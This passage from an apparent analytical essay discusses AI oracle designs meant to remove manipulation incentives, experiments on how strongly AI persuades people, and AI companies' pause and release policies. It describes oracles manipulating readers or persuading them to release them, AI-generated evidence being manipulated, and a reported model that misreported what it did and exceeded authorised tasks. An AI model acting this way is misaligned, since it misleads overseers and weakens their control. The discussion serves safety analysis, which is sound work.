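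Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer to a question about some future quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" happens. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
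3. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

If an oracle gives the answer o when asked to predict a quantity F, its reward could be −(F − o)² if the answer is erased before anyone reads it, and zero otherwise. The oracle does best by giving its expected value for F in the case where nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by influencing readers, because its reward is always zero when someone reads the answer.

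Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because the company would then earn 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody read its predictions, so its predictions remained wrong when people did read them.

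This is useful for warnings. A city could ask how many people a flood would kill if nobody read the forecast, then act to prevent those deaths. In the causal analysis of *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so training gives it no incentive to influence that state. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures occur only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning.

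The 2017 design has demanding assumptions. The oracle must be unable to manipulate the scoring system, and it must optimize only for the reward for the current question. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The question also has to resolve when nobody has read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle's prediction about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody actually tests the treatment after an erasure.

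That last condition rules out the successor question in most forms. To score a prediction that a new model would be safe in full use, the company would have to put the model into full use after an erasure, without a report to guide the decision. If the company held the model back, it could never score the prediction. If it ran only a small trial, the oracle would learn to predict the results of small trials.

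The same paper describes a "low-bandwidth oracle", which can only choose from a short list of answers that people already consider safe to read. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no", which leaves no room for a persuasive argument. The design also requires the oracle to maximize only its next reward. The paper warns against splitting a long answer between several oracles unless people can score each part before asking for the next, because harmless parts might combine into a dangerous message.

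One proposal for questions whose answers are hard to judge even afterwards is to compare outcomes. For example, a funder could pay for the research project the oracle recommends and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This works for research grants, but a company can't release one model to the whole world and compare the result with a world in which it released another.

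Keeping an answer short also doesn't make it correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke were guarding against an oracle that persuades people to let it out of confinement, which a single word is unlikely to achieve. But if the overseer has asked whether to release a new model, a wrong "yes" is enough to get an unsafe model released.

### Whether people can hold to a refusal

Experiments on advice usually measure how far people move towards it. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, asked 118 students to state their confidence in each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, showed them GPT-3.5's answer and let them revise. The weight they gave the advice was

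(confidence afterwards − confidence before) / (1 − confidence before),

where both figures refer to the answer the AI recommended. A student who goes from 40% to 70% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

The students gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved and would have scored better by trusting it more. Calling the adviser an "expert" instead of an "AI chatbot" made no significant difference. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also adjusted their judgments too little in response to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues traced this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own impressions rather than to distrust of the AI.

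On this evidence, people find it easy to ignore an AI, perhaps too easy. But the advice was brief, the questions had known answers, and nobody had told the models to be persuasive. Zhang also found that students gave the advice about six percentage points more weight on topics they felt uncomfortable with, and an overseer who cannot check a report is likely to feel uncomfortable with its topic too.

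People resist much less when the AI argues with them. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

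The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had since practised against it.

Claims did not have to be true to persuade. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. An overseer should therefore give very little weight to a feeling that a report is honest.

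The participants were online volunteers discussing public policy, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. Safety reviewers know more about their subject and have reasons to be suspicious. But knowledge helped only a little in the experiments, where the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points with better-informed participants and 7.0 with less-informed ones. The AI also changed people's behaviour. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

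An overseer who plans to hear the argument before deciding whether to refuse is therefore taking a risk. She could instead write down her threshold, and the evidence that would meet it, before she reads the report. She could also cap the report's length or leave the decision to a colleague who has not talked to the model. Delay may help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Nobody has tested these precautions on decisions about releasing a model, and few companies would wait ten months to make one.

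### Refusing while competitors go ahead

Greenblatt expects companies that avoid deferring to AI to fall behind their competitors. Anthropic gave a related reason for changing its safety policy. Earlier versions had implied that it would pause development and deployment if it could not keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

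The threshold formula shows how much this argument could justify. Suppose a company's staying out of the race would increase by d the chance that somebody else causes an equally bad catastrophe. Declining then carries an expected loss of dL. With L at 999G, a d of 1% lowers the threshold from 0.999 to 0.989, and a d of 10% lowers it to 0.899. Competition can therefore change the right decision far more than lost profits can. But d can't be checked either, because nobody can observe what rivals would have done otherwise, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to set d high. Each company that goes ahead for this reason also gives its rivals the same reason to go ahead.

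Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match competitors who all have strong safety measures. The policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, because those systems might have manipulated the evidence. This is close to the successor question, but the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't.

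In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund weigh the arguments for and against dropping the company's commitment to pause. Such a commitment makes releasing a model without adequate protection more damaging to the company's reputation, and an actual pause would be a credible sign of danger that might prompt governments to act. Dropping it makes a release with unacceptable risks more likely, and other companies may weaken their own promises in response. On the other hand, the old policy already had an escape clause that applied if competitors lacked similar protections. It also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

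OpenAI showed that a leading company can hold back a release despite competitive pressure. On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off with persistence, since the new model was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

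However, OpenAI had an easier decision than someone overseeing a report that cannot be checked, because it was rejecting a model in which tests had found visible faults, rather than one that had passed tests nobody could fully trust. It also gave up less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, the company had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

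That same month, executives at Anthropic called on developers to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal. According to Reporter.gr, both companies also said they would limit the pace of their own internal development. The same formula supports slowing down together. If rivals also slow down, a company that declines adds less to the danger from others, so d falls and the threshold rises back towards 0.999.

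A slower pace also delays any benefits from the models, and any developer that stays outside the agreement gains an advantage. Companies would need to know whether their rivals were complying, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often lack enough information about competitors to tell which of its own conditions apply. Williams and Freund conclude that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation, which would bind companies that do not want to slow down.
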